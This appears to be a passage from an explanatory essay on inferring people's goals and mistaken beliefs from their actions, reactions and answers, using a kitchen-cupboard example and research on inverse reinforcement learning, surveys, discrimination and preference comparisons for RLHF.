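Someone who has forgotten how the cupboards were filled may have to guess, which gives the reversed belief a probability of 0.5. Even a 20% chance of forgetting then weakens the odds more than the 30% chance of not noticing. The observer should raise the estimated chance of forgetting as time passes, and lower it if the person has used the cupboards since.

#### Hearing from someone else

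A person who was out during the swap may have learned about it from a message. If a message informs them as well as watching would, a 50% chance that they received one brings the odds from 1:9 to nearly even. Someone who watched the filling may also become mistaken later, if they are wrongly told that the housemate has moved the tea. An observer who tracks only what the person could see would miss both cases.

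#### Not knowing what was visible

Finally, the observer may know about the swap but not whether the person was there. If there is an 80% chance that the person watched it, the odds are almost the same as when the observer knows nothing about access, because watching the swap and missing it shift the odds in opposite directions and the two effects nearly cancel out.

If the observer then learns that the person wanted tea, they can reason as participants did about the food carts. Opening the left cupboard raises the probability that a tea drinker was out during the swap from 0.20 to 0.64. If the observer didn't know the goal, the probability would stay at 0.20, because when half of each group want coffee, people who watched the swap and people who missed it are equally likely to open the left door.

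Someone with a good view of the room may still misunderstand what their actions do. A cook who has the hob knobs mixed up can see the pan, the burners and the knobs clearly. An observer who suspects this mistake should find out whether the cook has ever seen which burner each knob lights.

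## Watching what the person does once the outcome is known

A cook who turns the wrong knob soon finds out, because the wrong burner lights. People see the outcomes of most of their actions, and an observer can watch what they do next. Someone who acted on a mistaken belief will usually change what they're doing when the outcome contradicts it, while someone who got what they wanted has no reason to.

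In the kitchen, the person opens the left cupboard and finds coffee. At that point, the odds are 4:1 that they want coffee and have a correct belief about the cupboards, rather than want tea and have a reversed belief. Suppose someone who wants coffee takes it with probability 0.9, and closes the door and tries the right-hand cupboard with probability 0.1, while for someone who wants tea the probabilities are swapped. If the person closes the door and tries the right-hand cupboard, the odds become 4 × 0.1 to 1 × 0.9, or 4:9. If they take the coffee, the odds become 36:1.

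This test gives the same ratios as the tin of tea and the glass doors, but the observer doesn't have to arrange anything, because the person's own mistake creates the test. The student in the food-truck study gave observers a similar test. Baker and colleagues describe the inference that he likes Mexican food as stronger once he has walked round the building than when he sets out, and stronger still once he has seen the Lebanese truck and turned back.

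Like taking the tin, closing the door is evidence of the goal but leaves the odds of a mistake against a slip at 9:4.

### Keeping the goal fixed while the belief changes

Over a week of breakfasts, the observer keeps the person's goal the same and updates the belief after each outcome, as the food-truck model does within a single walk:

Pr(G, b₁ | a₁, …, aₙ) ∝ Pr(G, b₁) × Pr(a₁ | b₁, G) × Pr(a₂ | b₂, G) × … × Pr(aₙ | bₙ, G)

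G is the goal, b₁ is the belief before the first action, and a₁ to aₙ are the actions. Each later belief follows from the one before it and from what the person saw in between.

Suppose the observer can hear only which cupboard the person opens first each morning. The person starts with the left one on Monday and the right one on Tuesday and Wednesday. The table compares an observer who assumes the person can learn from Monday's coffee with one who assumes the person's belief never changes.

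| Explanation of Monday | Belief updated | Belief never changes |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted tea, had the cupboards reversed | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| Wanted tea, knew where it was, slipped | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| Wanted coffee, knew where it was | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Wanted coffee, had the cupboards reversed, slipped | 0.00 | 0.18 |

Both observers conclude that the person probably wants tea, but the second has almost ruled out that the person had the cupboards reversed. If someone with that mistaken belief can never correct it, two trips to the right-hand cupboard are strong evidence that the person knew which cupboard was which from the start. The second observer also ignores the order of the choices, so it would give the same answer if the trip to the left had come last.

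The first observer can become as sure as they like about the goal by listening for another week, but the odds of a mistake against a slip will still be 9 to 4, because by Tuesday both kinds of tea drinker know where the tea is and behave alike. Further evidence about Monday's belief has to come from Monday or earlier.

### People who are still learning

In the kitchen, the observer can see the coffee too, so they know what the person has just learned. But often the outcome is private, such as how much someone enjoyed a film, and the observer has to infer it along with the goal.

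*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studied a robot in this position. A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines, or "arms", whose payouts the player has to discover. This one had four arms, each paying 1 or nothing, and lasted 50 rounds. In each round, a simulated person chose an arm, the robot decided which arm to pull, and only the person saw the payout.

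One of the simulated people stayed with an arm after a win and switched to another at random after a loss. This is a poor way to play, because the person leaves even the best arm after a loss, but it lets the robot work out every payout from the person's next choice. With the robot's help, this person scored an average of 3.5 less over the 50 rounds than someone who always pulls the best arm. The best unassisted strategy scored 3.2 less. A person who reacts plainly to each outcome can therefore be easier to understand than one who learns more efficiently.

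Chan and colleagues also measured what happens when an observer ignores the person's learning. After watching five choices, an observer who assumed that the person already knew the best arm, and only slipped now and then, estimated the payouts less accurately than one who assumed the right learning rule. This was true for all five learning rules they tried, and for three of them, the first observer's estimate was worse than the starting guess.

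Assuming the wrong learning rule can also do harm. One simulated person usually chose the arm with the best average so far. A robot trained on that rule raised the person's winnings by 2.13. Another robot lowered them by 2.18 because it was trained on people who choose each arm with a probability equal to their estimate of the chance that it is the best. The researchers had no data on how real people learn in such games, so nobody knows which robot would suit them.

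#### Assuming that the learner improves

Other methods need less detail about the learning rule. *Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the learner's behaviour gets better over time. The observer compares earlier and later behaviour and looks for a reward that would make the change an improvement. If someone opens the left cupboard less and less often, what they find there is probably not what they want. Once the observer has worked out the learner's goal, it can pursue that goal directly, and in simulations it could outperform the learner.

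Later versions make more specific assumptions about the learning process. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020), the observer sees the learner's policy parameters, the numbers that determine its choices, after every update. This is possible when the learner is a computer program. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) needs only the learner's actions and the situations in which it took them, but assumes that the observer knows the size of each learning step. An observer watching a person make breakfast knows neither the parameters nor the step size.

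#### What doctors seem to have learned

Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, try to recover the whole course of a person's beliefs as well as the reward. Their main example is doctors matching donated livers to patients. The data contain each organ, the patients waiting for it and the patient who received it, but not how well the doctors thought each transplant had gone. The method fills this gap in steps:

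1. Guess how well each past decision turned out in the doctor's eyes.
2. Work out how those outcomes would have changed the doctor's beliefs about which features of a match matter.
3. Check whether the resulting beliefs explain the doctor's choices, and favour the guesses that do.
4. Adjust the estimates of the true reward and the doctor's starting belief, then repeat.

A second version drops the learning rule and assumes only that beliefs change smoothly.

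They tested both on simulated doctors, whose beliefs they knew. For a doctor who learned by Bayes' rule, the first version had an average error of 0.14, compared with 0.21 for a standard method that assumes no learning. Dividing the record into ten periods and analysing each separately gave an error of 0.41, about the same as assuming that all eight features mattered equally (0.40). An observer therefore shouldn't analyse each episode in isolation, because people carry most of their beliefs over from one episode to the next.

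They then applied the second version to real American data from 1995 to 2020. It estimated that doctors gave much more weight to two blood measurements, creatinine and INR, during the 2000s, then less towards the end of the decade, and more again from 2015. A scoring system that relies heavily on both had come into use in 2002. Doctors later made more exceptions to it, and new rules limited the exceptions in 2015. The estimates match these events, which is encouraging because the method had no information about them.

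It is less clear that the doctors' beliefs changed. The method holds the true reward fixed and treats every shift in the doctors' choices as a change in their beliefs about good matches. But a doctor who follows a new scoring system may have been persuaded by it or may just be complying with it, and the choices would look the same. Hüyük and colleagues say they don't claim to identify anyone's real intentions.

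#### How much a successful learner reveals

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, asked what an observer can hope to learn from people who eventually get things right. They define a person's regret after T choices as

regret = T × (reward of the best action) − (total reward of the actions taken)

A "no-regret" learner's average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. The observer can find out what such a person likes best by the simple rule of assuming they want whatever they chose last time. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from following this rule is at most 1 more than the upper limit on the learner's own regret.

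The observer can't learn how strong the preference is. Someone who takes coffee from the left cupboard every morning has no regret whether they love coffee and find tea worthless or like both equally. Any estimate of the preference's strength will be far from the truth in at least one of these cases, and watching for another year won't improve it.

An observer can measure a person's preferences better if the person keeps making occasional poor choices according to the softmax rule. The observer can then estimate how much the person values each option from how often they choose it, and the average error shrinks as the choices accumulate.

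Both results assume that learning eventually succeeds, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues offer no guarantee about a person who never discovers the mistake. This is one of the cases an observer in the kitchen most needs to worry about.

### What a reaction adds

Before the person takes the coffee or closes the door, their face may show what they think of finding it.

| | Wanted coffee | Wanted tea |
|---|---|---|
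| Expected coffee in this cupboard | Pleased, not surprised | Annoyed at the slip, not surprised by the coffee |
| Expected tea in this cupboard | Pleased, surprised | Disappointed, surprised |

Surprise depends on how probable the person thought the outcome was, so it is evidence of their belief. Disappointment also depends on how much they wanted something else. We can treat it as the gap between the utility they expected and the utility they got. For a tea drinker who finds coffee, this is

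disappointment = (probability they gave to tea) × (utility of tea − utility of coffee)

Someone who was 90% sure of finding tea and prefers it by 6 units is disappointed by 5.4 units, as is someone who was 50% sure and prefers it by 10.8. A stronger belief can make up for a weaker desire here, just as it could for Harold at the locked library. Surprise helps to tell the two people apart, because the first should be much more surprised than the second.

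Surprise also helps to separate a mistake from a slip. Suppose people look surprised 80% of the time if they had the cupboards reversed and 10% if they didn't. The person opens the left cupboard, looks surprised, closes it and opens the right one. The odds of a mistake against a slip rise from 9:4 to 18:1, and the probability that the person wanted tea and had the cupboards reversed is 0.89. It would be 0.53 if we didn't count the surprise as evidence.

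Wu, Baker, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2018), in *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*, tested what people infer from such reactions. They varied whether a character wanted an outcome, expected it and caused it. In all cases, participants could tell what the character had wanted. They found it harder to tell what the character had believed, and when the character only watched events, their success depended on seeing the reaction to the expected outcome as well as to the actual one. In the kitchen example, if the person smiles while reaching for the door and the smile fades when the door opens, that is better evidence of a mistaken belief than a frown at the coffee alone.

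Reactions are easy to misread. People hide disappointment from a host, and someone who looks startled at an open cupboard may have seen a spider.

### Patterns that can mislead an observer

Someone who mixed up the cupboards may not switch right away, and people can also switch without having been mistaken. The table shows the pattern each explanation would produce over several mornings, if we ignore slips.

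| Explanation | On first finding coffee | On later mornings |
|---|---|---|
| Wants coffee, knows where it is | Takes it | Left, and takes coffee |
| Wants tea, was mistaken | Closes the door, opens the right one | Right |
| The same, but never sees what is in the jar | Carries the jar off | Left, indefinitely |
| The same, but the jars often get moved | Closes the door, opens the right one | Left a few more times, then right |
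| The same, but learns slowly | Closes the door, opens the right one | Left, with surprise, then gradually right |
| Wants tea, opens the left door from habit | Closes the door, opens the right one | Left without surprise, then right the same morning |
| Wanted coffee, later wants tea | Takes it | Left, then right from some morning on |
| Wanted tea, settled for coffee | Takes it | Right |

#### Outcomes the person never sees

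Suppose the person is packing a hamper for someone else, takes an unlabelled jar from the left cupboard without opening it, and never learns that it contained coffee. The observer then learns nothing new from seeing them take the jar, and the odds stay at 4:1.

If there is only an even chance that the person looked inside, a mistaken tea drinker takes the jar with probability 0.5 instead of 0.1. Taking the jar then moves the odds to 7.2:1 instead of 36:1. So before treating the next action as a response to the outcome, an observer has to ask whether the person saw it.

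#### Noisy outcomes

Suppose the jars in a shared kitchen get put back in the wrong place one day in four, and a tea drinker is 90% sure that the tea is normally kept in the left cupboard. Finding coffee there is three times as probable if they are wrong, so their confidence falls to 75%, and they can still sensibly try the left cupboard first the next morning. Finding coffee again lowers their confidence to 50%, and a third time lowers it to 25%, so they may reasonably open the left cupboard first for three mornings running.

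An observer who sees only the first door opened each morning could easily mistake the tea drinker for a coffee lover. The next action is more useful evidence, because on each of those mornings the tea drinker closes the left door and goes to the right one.

Noise also makes it risky to assume that later choices have better results. Hüyük and colleagues tried a method that ranked later transplant decisions above earlier ones, and its errors were about three times as large as those from assuming that every feature mattered equally. Sicker patients may arrive later, and some will do badly however good the decision was.

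#### Slow learners

Some people need to see the coffee several times before they remember where it is. If each sighting has a 30% chance of correcting the belief for good, a mistaken tea drinker opens the left cupboard on the second morning with probability 0.66. A second trip to the left then raises the odds from 4:1 to only about 5.5:1, whereas an observer who assumes that everyone learns at once would put them at 36:1. Even after five mornings on the left, the odds are about 16:1.

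*IBCB* (2024) covers a related case where the learner updates only after a whole batch of decisions, so its behaviour changes in jumps. Hüyük and colleagues also simulated a doctor who learned what mattered and then partly forgot it. For this doctor, the smooth version of their method had an average error of 0.140, barely better than the 0.154 of the method that assumes no learning.

#### Habits

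Someone who has used the left cupboard for years may open it before thinking about what they want, so their first move is weak evidence of either belief or goal. Like the slow learner, they keep opening the left door and then going to the right, but they aren't surprised, because they could have said where the tea was if asked.

A habit is harder to detect in someone who also accepts whatever it leads to. If a person opens the left cupboard every morning and drinks the coffee inside, an observer can't tell habit from preference by watching more mornings like these.

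#### Goals that change with experience

A coffee drinker who wakes up wanting tea will go to the right-hand cupboard, and so will a tea drinker who has discovered their mistake. If a person's goal has a 10% chance of changing each night, going left on Monday and right on Tuesday favours the mistaken tea drinker over the coffee drinker who changed their mind by only 9 to 4. An observer who assumes that goals are fixed would overlook the change of mind.

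The person's reaction on Monday after the door opened can help distinguish a mistaken belief from a later change of goal. If the person took the coffee, a coffee drinker who later changed their mind is four times as probable as a tea drinker who had been mistaken. People should correct a belief after an outcome contradicts it, but their goal can change even after they get the coffee they wanted.

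Sometimes a person's tastes stay the same while their knowledge of those tastes changes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the example of someone who watches films of many genres before discovering that they like thrillers best. Their early choices reflect a mistaken belief about themselves. A recommendation system that treats those choices as settled preferences will keep suggesting the wrong films.

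#### People who settle for what they found

A tea drinker who finds coffee may decide to drink it anyway. If tea drinkers do this 40% of the time, taking the coffee moves the odds to 9:1 in favour of a coffee drinker, instead of 36:1. The person's choice the next morning usually helps separate the two. They now know where the tea is and can get it just as easily, so if they want tea, they should open the right-hand cupboard first. If they do, the odds return to even. If they do it again the day after, the odds become 9:1 in favour of a mistaken tea drinker.

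This works only if getting the tea is no more trouble than getting the coffee. If the right-hand cupboard is above the fridge and you need a stool to reach it, a person with a mild preference for tea may go on drinking coffee for years.

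## Asking about beliefs and goals directly

Someone who would rather have tea but never bothers to fetch the stool to reach it could mislead an observer about their preference for years, though a friend could quickly find out by asking.

The observer in the kitchen can ask the person what they want, what they believe, or what they would do if the facts were different. The observer can also tell the person the facts and watch whether they change course. Suppose the person has reached for the left-hand door but hasn't opened it yet. The odds are still 4:1 that they want coffee and have a correct belief, rather than want tea and have a reversed one.

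### Treating an answer as an observation

An answer enters the model in the same way as an action. The observer multiplies the probability of each pair of belief and goal by the probability that someone with that pair would give that answer:

Pr(belief, goal | action, answer) ∝ Pr(belief, goal | action) × Pr(answer | belief, goal)

The last factor allows for error, since people mishear, misspeak and sometimes fib. Suppose the person answers correctly 95% of the time and says they want tea. The odds become 4 × 0.05 to 1 × 0.95, or 4:19. If they answered correctly only 80% of the time, the odds would be even.

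The observer asked only about the drink, but the answer is also evidence about the belief. Over all four pairs, it raises the probability that the person has the cupboards reversed from 0.20 to 0.61, because a tea drinker who reaches left has probably made a mistake. If the observer instead asks where the tea is, and the person says "on the left", the probability that they want tea rises from 0.26 to 0.76. A reliable answer about either the belief or the goal is evidence about both only because the observer has seen the person reach. Before the reach, the answer "tea" would have raised the probability that they want tea to 0.95 but left the probability of a reversed belief at 0.20.

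Like the glass doors, a hypothetical question supplies the facts, so the answer depends on the person's goal. The observer can ask, "If the coffee were on the left and the tea on the right, which would you open?" The question has to state where each drink is. If the observer instead asks, "What if somebody had swapped them?", both people answer "the right one", because each imagines a change from what they already believe.

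The observer can also tell the person that the coffee is on the left and the tea is on the right. A tea drinker who had them reversed should then go right, and a coffee drinker should keep going left. The table assumes that people predict their own choices correctly 90% of the time and act on what they are told, also 90% of the time.

| What the observer does | Response | Coffee, correct belief : tea, reversed belief | Mistake : slip, if they want tea |
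|---|---|---|---|
| Asks what they want | "Tea" | 4:19 | 9:4 |
| Asks where the tea is | "On the left" | 4:19 | 43:1 |
| Asks what they would do if the coffee were on the left and the tea on the right | "Open the right one" | 4:9 | 9:4 |
| Tells them where both are | Goes to the right | 4:9 | 9:4 |

Only asking about the belief distinguishes a mistake from a slip. A helper who only needs to know which drink to hand over should ask about the goal, because the answer puts the probability of tea at 0.87.

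Telling people the facts can correct a mistaken belief, but the observer can't measure the belief once it has been corrected, so the observer should ask about it first. Someone who keeps going left after being told may do so because they distrust the observer, which weakens the test just as failing to look through the glass doors did.

A wrong answer can be more likely under one explanation than under the other. A polite guest who wants tea may say "coffee, thanks" because the host's coffee jar is already out. If 40% of tea drinkers would do this, the answer "coffee" moves the odds to 9.5:1 instead of 76:1. Asking again won't help much, because a guest who said "coffee" out of politeness will do so again.

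### What a statement about belief commits someone to

People usually say that the tea might be or must be on the left, rather than that it is, and the observer has to turn those words into probabilities. In a study of players searching boxes for keys, Ying and colleagues estimated the minimum probability each word requires: 0.20 for "might" and "could", 0.30 for "may", 0.70 for "likely", 0.75 for "believes", 0.80 for "should", and 0.95 for "must". "Knows" also requires the belief to be true.

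A language model translates each sentence into a formal statement, such as "the player's probability for a key in box 1 is at least 0.20". The program then adds up the probabilities of the inferred beliefs for which the statement is true.

To get realistic sentences, the researchers asked 42 people to watch animations of a player in some of 20 puzzles and describe what the player believed at the start and when the animation stopped. After exclusions, they had 469 sentences. They then picked five sentences for each puzzle at each of these two points, two of them deliberately implausible, and asked 198 other people how likely the sentences were to be true.

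The model's scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.76. In one puzzle, the player walks away from box 3, finds box 2 empty, and comes back towards box 3. People's ratings and the model's scores both fell for the claim that the player now believes box 3 is empty. They fell less for the claim that the player believed this at the start, since the player might have believed it then or might just have thought box 2 was a better bet.

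A version that assumed the player knew where every key was scored only 0.10. The same model had done well in the simpler study by Ying and colleagues, where 100 participants watched players who did know. A model can therefore interpret statements about belief very well when nobody is mistaken, but do poorly when somebody is. GPT-4o, given pictures, a written account of the player's moves and examples of human ratings, scored 0.52 and tended to give high ratings to sentences that people found unlikely. It is a 2024 model, so its score is weak evidence about current models.

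The players in these puzzles never spoke, and the raters judged other people's descriptions of them. The experiment therefore tests what belief statements mean, not how honestly or accurately people describe their own beliefs. The minimum probabilities are also too literal for conversation. "The tea might be on the left" is true of someone who is certain that it is, but someone who is certain would rarely say "might". Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their model needs to account for how context changes what these words convey.

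The model's list of beliefs is also too coarse to distinguish "likely" from "must". The highest probability on the list short of certainty is 2/3, just below the 0.70 that "likely" requires, so both words are true of the same belief. An observer who wants to use the difference between those answers needs a finer list.

### Asking students what they expect to earn

Manski argued for measuring expectations because many combinations of expectations and preferences can explain the same choices. A student who chooses history over business may love history, or may underestimate what business graduates earn. Wiswall and Zafar (2011), in *Determinants of College Major Choice*, tried to separate preferences from expectations by asking students about their expectations, telling them the facts, and asking again.

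The participants were 488 undergraduates at New York University. In an online survey lasting about 90 minutes, they estimated what graduates in several groups of subjects earned. They also estimated what they would earn themselves with a degree in each group, including those they didn't plan to study, and how likely they were to graduate in each. They then saw the true national figures and answered the questions about themselves again.

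The second round of answers is what separates taste from belief. In a simplified form of their model,

log odds of choosing a subject = effect of beliefs about it + taste for it

Students who like a subject may also expect to earn well in it, so in a single round of answers, the effect of taste can look like an effect of expected earnings. But a student's taste for business presumably doesn't change in the few minutes it takes to read a table of salaries, so subtracting the first set of log odds from the second removes taste and leaves the effect of the change in beliefs.

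On average, the students overestimated the earnings of women with economics or business degrees by 31.1% and of men with the same degrees by 16.6%. Individual errors varied widely. One student in ten overestimated women's earnings in engineering and computer science by at least 33.2%, and another one in ten underestimated them by at least 46.7%.

Learning the truth about earnings changed students' plans only slightly. Wiswall and Zafar estimate that a 1% rise in expected earnings in every period of working life raises the chance of completing a subject by 0.03% to 0.07%. An analysis that used only the first round of answers gave much larger effects. They conclude that taste is the main influence on the choice of subject.

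However, "taste" here includes anything that stayed fixed during the survey, including the difficulty of switching subjects, which is why taste mattered more for third-year students than for first-years. The method also assumes that the salary figures changed only the beliefs the survey measured. If a student reads that engineers earn more than she thought and concludes that the work must be dull, the model will wrongly treat her reaction as indifference to money. The estimates are also based on students' reported chances of graduating in each subject rather than on the degrees they took.

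### Prejudice or a false belief about a group

Employers who turn down members of one group may dislike them or may underestimate their abilities. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, reviewed 105 economics papers that tested for discrimination. Of these, 49 tested whether the discrimination came from preferences or beliefs, but only seven tested whether the beliefs were wrong.

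An example with numbers from their model shows the problem. An employer estimates a worker's ability by giving 80% of the weight to a test score and 20% to what the employer believes is the average for the worker's group. For most workers, the employer believes this average is 5 and hires anyone whose estimated ability is at least 6, which requires a test score of at least 6.25.

Now consider two employers who make identical hiring decisions, both requiring a score of 6.75 from members of group F. The first knows that this group's average is also 5 but requires an estimated ability of 6.4 from its members. The second requires an estimated ability of 6 from everyone but thinks group F's average is 3.

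Economists often try to settle this by comparing hiring decisions with workers' real abilities. Suppose the true average for group F is 4.5. A researcher who assumes the second employer knows this will calculate that the employer demands an ability of 6.3 from group F, and will report a prejudice that doesn't exist.

Asking the employer what they think the group's average is would reveal the mistake. If asking isn't possible, the researcher can supply more evidence about each worker. With two test scores instead of one, the employer relies less on the supposed group average. The extra score that the mistaken employer requires from group F falls from 0.5 to 0.25, while the prejudiced employer's falls only to 0.45. This works only if the second test is the same kind as the first, because an employer may trust some kinds of evidence more for one group than for another.

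Bohren and colleagues ran a hiring experiment in which they tried both asking people what they believed and telling them the facts. Some participants, the "workers", answered a set of questions. Others, the "employers", saw 20 worker profiles and stated the highest wage they would pay each worker. The profiles gave the worker's country, gender, age and a few trivial details such as favourite films. Employers earned more if the worker they hired had answered more questions correctly.

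Employers offered lower wages to Americans than to Indians, although the Americans had performed slightly better, if anything. If we assume, as is usual, that the employers' beliefs were correct, this looks like a preference for hiring Indians. But when asked how each group had performed, the employers wrongly said that the Americans had done much worse. That mistake accounted for most of the wage gap.

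The researchers then told the employers each group's average score and asked them to make offers to 10 more workers. The offers moved in the direction that would correct the mistake. Bohren and colleagues suggest that this step can also reveal when people hold a false belief because they dislike a group, since those people would be unlikely to act differently when told the truth. But an employer who distrusts the figures wouldn't act differently either, so the researcher should also ask whether the employer believes the figures.

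### People with a stake in the answer

Suppose the coffee in the left cupboard belongs to the observer. A person caught reaching for it has a good reason to say they were looking for tea. If half of the people who wanted coffee would say this, the answer "tea" leaves the odds at about 2:1 that the person wanted coffee. The observer can make the answer more informative by giving the person whatever they ask for, because someone who wanted coffee would then get tea if they lied.

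Lying about beliefs is harder to discourage. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (Tsakas, 2021) gives the example of Democrats and Republicans who report very different chances of their candidate winning. They may really disagree or be exaggerating out of loyalty.

Researchers often pay people for accurate answers. In one such scheme, a person who reports a probability of r for an event wins a fixed prize with probability 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the chance is 40% is most likely to win the prize by reporting 40%.

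This breaks down if the prize is worth more to the person in one state of the world than in another, the same difficulty that affected bets. Tsakas shows that

reported odds = true odds × (value of the prize if the event happens / value if it doesn't)

Suppose the woman whose husband is paralysed thinks he has a 40% chance of recovering, and money would be worth three times as much to her if he recovered. The payment is meant to keep her honest, but she now has a reason to exaggerate. Weighting the odds by the value of money changes them from 2:3 to 2:1, so she does best by reporting 67%.

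#### Detecting a misreport

Tsakas's test for this needs one extra choice. Suppose the researcher can pay for a treatment that would improve the husband's chances a little. The woman chooses between two tosses of a fair coin:

- Heads, she gets the prize and he gets the treatment. Tails, neither happens.
- Heads, she gets only the prize. Tails, he gets only the treatment.

He gets the treatment half the time in either case, so her choice can't affect his health. It affects only whether she receives the prize when he is treated, and so more likely to recover, or when he is untreated. If the treatment raises his chance of recovery from 40% to 50%, the prize is worth an expected 2.0 units to her with the treatment and 1.8 without it, so she picks the first toss. This preference has the same cause as her exaggerated report. Tsakas proves that a person who prefers the first toss has reported a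 higher probability than they believe, and one who prefers the second has reported a lower one. A person who is indifferent has reported their actual belief.

The test shows the direction of the misreport but not its size, and it assumes that she cares about the treatment only because it may help him recover. The result is also theoretical and hasn't been tested in an experiment. Tsakas treats partisan exaggeration as another case of having a stake in the outcome. But a loyal Democrat may enjoy sounding confident whoever wins, and the coin tosses wouldn't detect that pleasure, which comes from giving the answer rather than from the prize.

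#### Asking about something else

The researcher can infer the belief itself by using a proxy, as with the bets on whether the husband had received a new drug or a placebo. Tsakas shows that this doesn't require a clinical trial. Suppose a doctor predicts that the husband will recover, but the woman learns that the doctor has a 50% chance of being a charlatan whose predictions are worthless. She cares whether her husband recovers, but once that is settled, she has no stake in the doctor's competence.

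The researcher therefore asks her how likely it is that the doctor is a charlatan if her husband recovers, and how likely if he doesn't, and pays her for accuracy. Suppose she says 0.4 and 0.7. Weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is, these must average to 0.5, her current probability that the doctor is a charlatan. So after hearing the prediction, she must give recovery a probability of 2/3. By Bayes' rule, her probability of recovery if the doctor is a charlatan is 2/3 × 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or about 0.53. A charlatan's prediction gives her no information about recovery, so this is also the probability she gave recovery before she heard it.

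A similar method works for beliefs about proportions. An adviser who won't give an honest forecast of a candidate's share of the vote may still say how likely a randomly chosen voter is to be a woman, first if that voter supports the candidate and then if they don't. If half of all voters are women and the adviser says 0.6 and 0.45, the adviser must expect the candidate to get one third of the vote.

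These methods rely on questions few people can readily answer, such as how likely a doctor is to be a charlatan if a patient gets better. The calculation also assumes that the answers follow Bayes' rule. For people who don't update this way, Tsakas suggests making a correction based on separate data about how they do update. In a kitchen, it is usually easier to find a question that the person has no reason to answer misleadingly.

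### Questions that change the belief

A question can also correct the mistake it was meant to measure. For example, "Isn't the tea in the other one?" is a strong hint. Suppose it leads half of the people with a reversed belief to correct it before answering. Without the hint, the answer "on the right" would move the odds to 76:1 in favour of a coffee drinker with a correct belief. With the hint, it moves them only to 7.6:1, because many tea drinkers who were mistaken now give that answer too.

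A leading question can make someone who was right about the cupboards start to doubt it, and "Would you like some tea?" can give someone the idea of having tea. An open question, such as "Where do you keep the tea?", suggests less. If the observer has to ask a leading question, the answer is evidence of what the person believes after hearing it, and the model should include the change in belief that the question causes.

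Wiswall and Zafar considered whether asking students twice had made them think harder and change their answers. If so, the changes should have been unrelated to how wrong the students had been. But students who had underestimated graduates' earnings tended to raise their own expected earnings, by about 0.08% for every 1% of error. The researchers had also randomly varied the information they gave students at an intermediate stage, and those who saw more specific figures responded more. An observer with enough people to study can do something similar by questioning only some of them and comparing how the two groups behave.

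### When it is better to keep watching

Asking people a question interrupts them, while watching them usually doesn't. In the kitchen, the person is about to open the door and find coffee. Their next action will match their goal 90% of the time, so an answer has to be right more than 90% of the time to be better evidence.

We can also work out what the question is worth. Suppose a helper will hand over one drink, the wrong drink means a loss of 10 units, and only the two leading explanations matter. A helper who acts at once will choose coffee and be wrong 20% of the time, for an expected loss of 2 units. Waiting for the next action reduces the expected loss to 1 unit, and asking instead reduces it to 0.5. The question is therefore worth asking only if the loss from interrupting is less than 0.5 units when the helper can wait, or less than 1.5 units when the helper has to act now.

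Watching also works better than asking when people don't know the answer. The film viewer who hasn't yet discovered thrillers can't say that thrillers are the best choice. A person who opens the left door from habit will correctly tell you that the tea is on the right, but will still open the left door tomorrow.

An AI agent often has more reason to ask, because it may act before it sees the user's next move. In an example from Ruan and colleagues, a user asks the agent to reinstall a package, but the program is running in a different Python environment. Asking "Do you want me to reinstall it?" doesn't help, because a mistaken user and one who wants a clean reinstall will both say yes. The agent could instead say that the package is already installed, but in a different environment from the one the program uses, and ask whether to go ahead. This gives the mistaken user a reason to change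 the request, while the other user can confirm it.

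## Asking for comparisons between courses of action

An observer can show someone two courses of action and ask which they prefer. The person doesn't have to state a goal or assign a probability to a belief. Engineers use answers like these to train language models and other AI systems, in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A program collects many comparisons and searches for a reward function that would explain them.

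A comparison can still fail to change the observer's odds. Suppose the observer shows the person in the kitchen two clips of a robot, one of it walking to the left cupboard and one of it walking to the right. Someone who wants coffee and knows it is in the left cupboard will prefer the first clip, and so will someone who wants tea but mistakenly believes it is there. Each imagines the robot going on to pour the drink they want, so the odds stay at 4:1. If the clips ran until the robot had poured the drink, the two people would choose differently.

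### Three ways to score an unfinished path

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, illustrate the problem with a robot on a grid. A person who wants the robot to reach a treasure quickly compares two paths, one step left, away from the treasure, or two steps towards it. Someone who knows that the left edge is a dead end will choose the two steps towards the treasure. But someone who wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right will choose the step left as a shortcut.

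Suppose the grid is a row of seven squares, with the robot on square 2 and a treasure worth 10 points on square 7, and each step subtracts 1 point. From square 1, the robot needs six more steps, so a well-informed person expects 10 − 6 = 4 points from there. The mistaken person thinks it needs only one step and expects 9. From square 4, where the other path ends, both expect 7.

The observer also needs a rule for how people score paths, and Marklund and Van Roy compare three. In the table, r is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, and V(s_T) is what the person expects to gain after the path ends in state s_T. V* is the value of a state to someone who acts as well as possible, and Q* is the value of taking a particular action in that state and acting as well as possible afterward.

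| Rule | Score of a path | Left and right paths, no wrapping | Left and right paths, if the grid wraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) | −1 and −2 | −1 and −2 |
| Cumulative advantage | Σ [Q*(sₜ, aₜ) − V*(sₜ)] | −2 and 0 | 0 and −3 |
| Bootstrapped return | Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(s_T) | 3 and 5 | 8 and 5 |

The softmax choice rule turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If people score paths by bootstrapped return and β is 1, the mistaken person chooses the left path 95% of the time and the well-informed person 12% of the time.

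Partial return counts only the reward collected on the path itself, so it favours the shorter path whatever the person believes. A learner that uses this rule can't represent the person's beliefs about what comes next. If the person prefers the left path more strongly than one saved step would justify, the learner has to assign reward to square 1 itself.

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed scoring paths by regret, which is cumulative advantage with the sign reversed and measures how far each step falls short of the best one available. They compare a car speeding towards a brick wall with one that avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first car has lost nothing yet, so it has the higher partial return, but most of us would rather be in the second. In a grid-world task, regret predicted people's comparisons better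 than partial return did.

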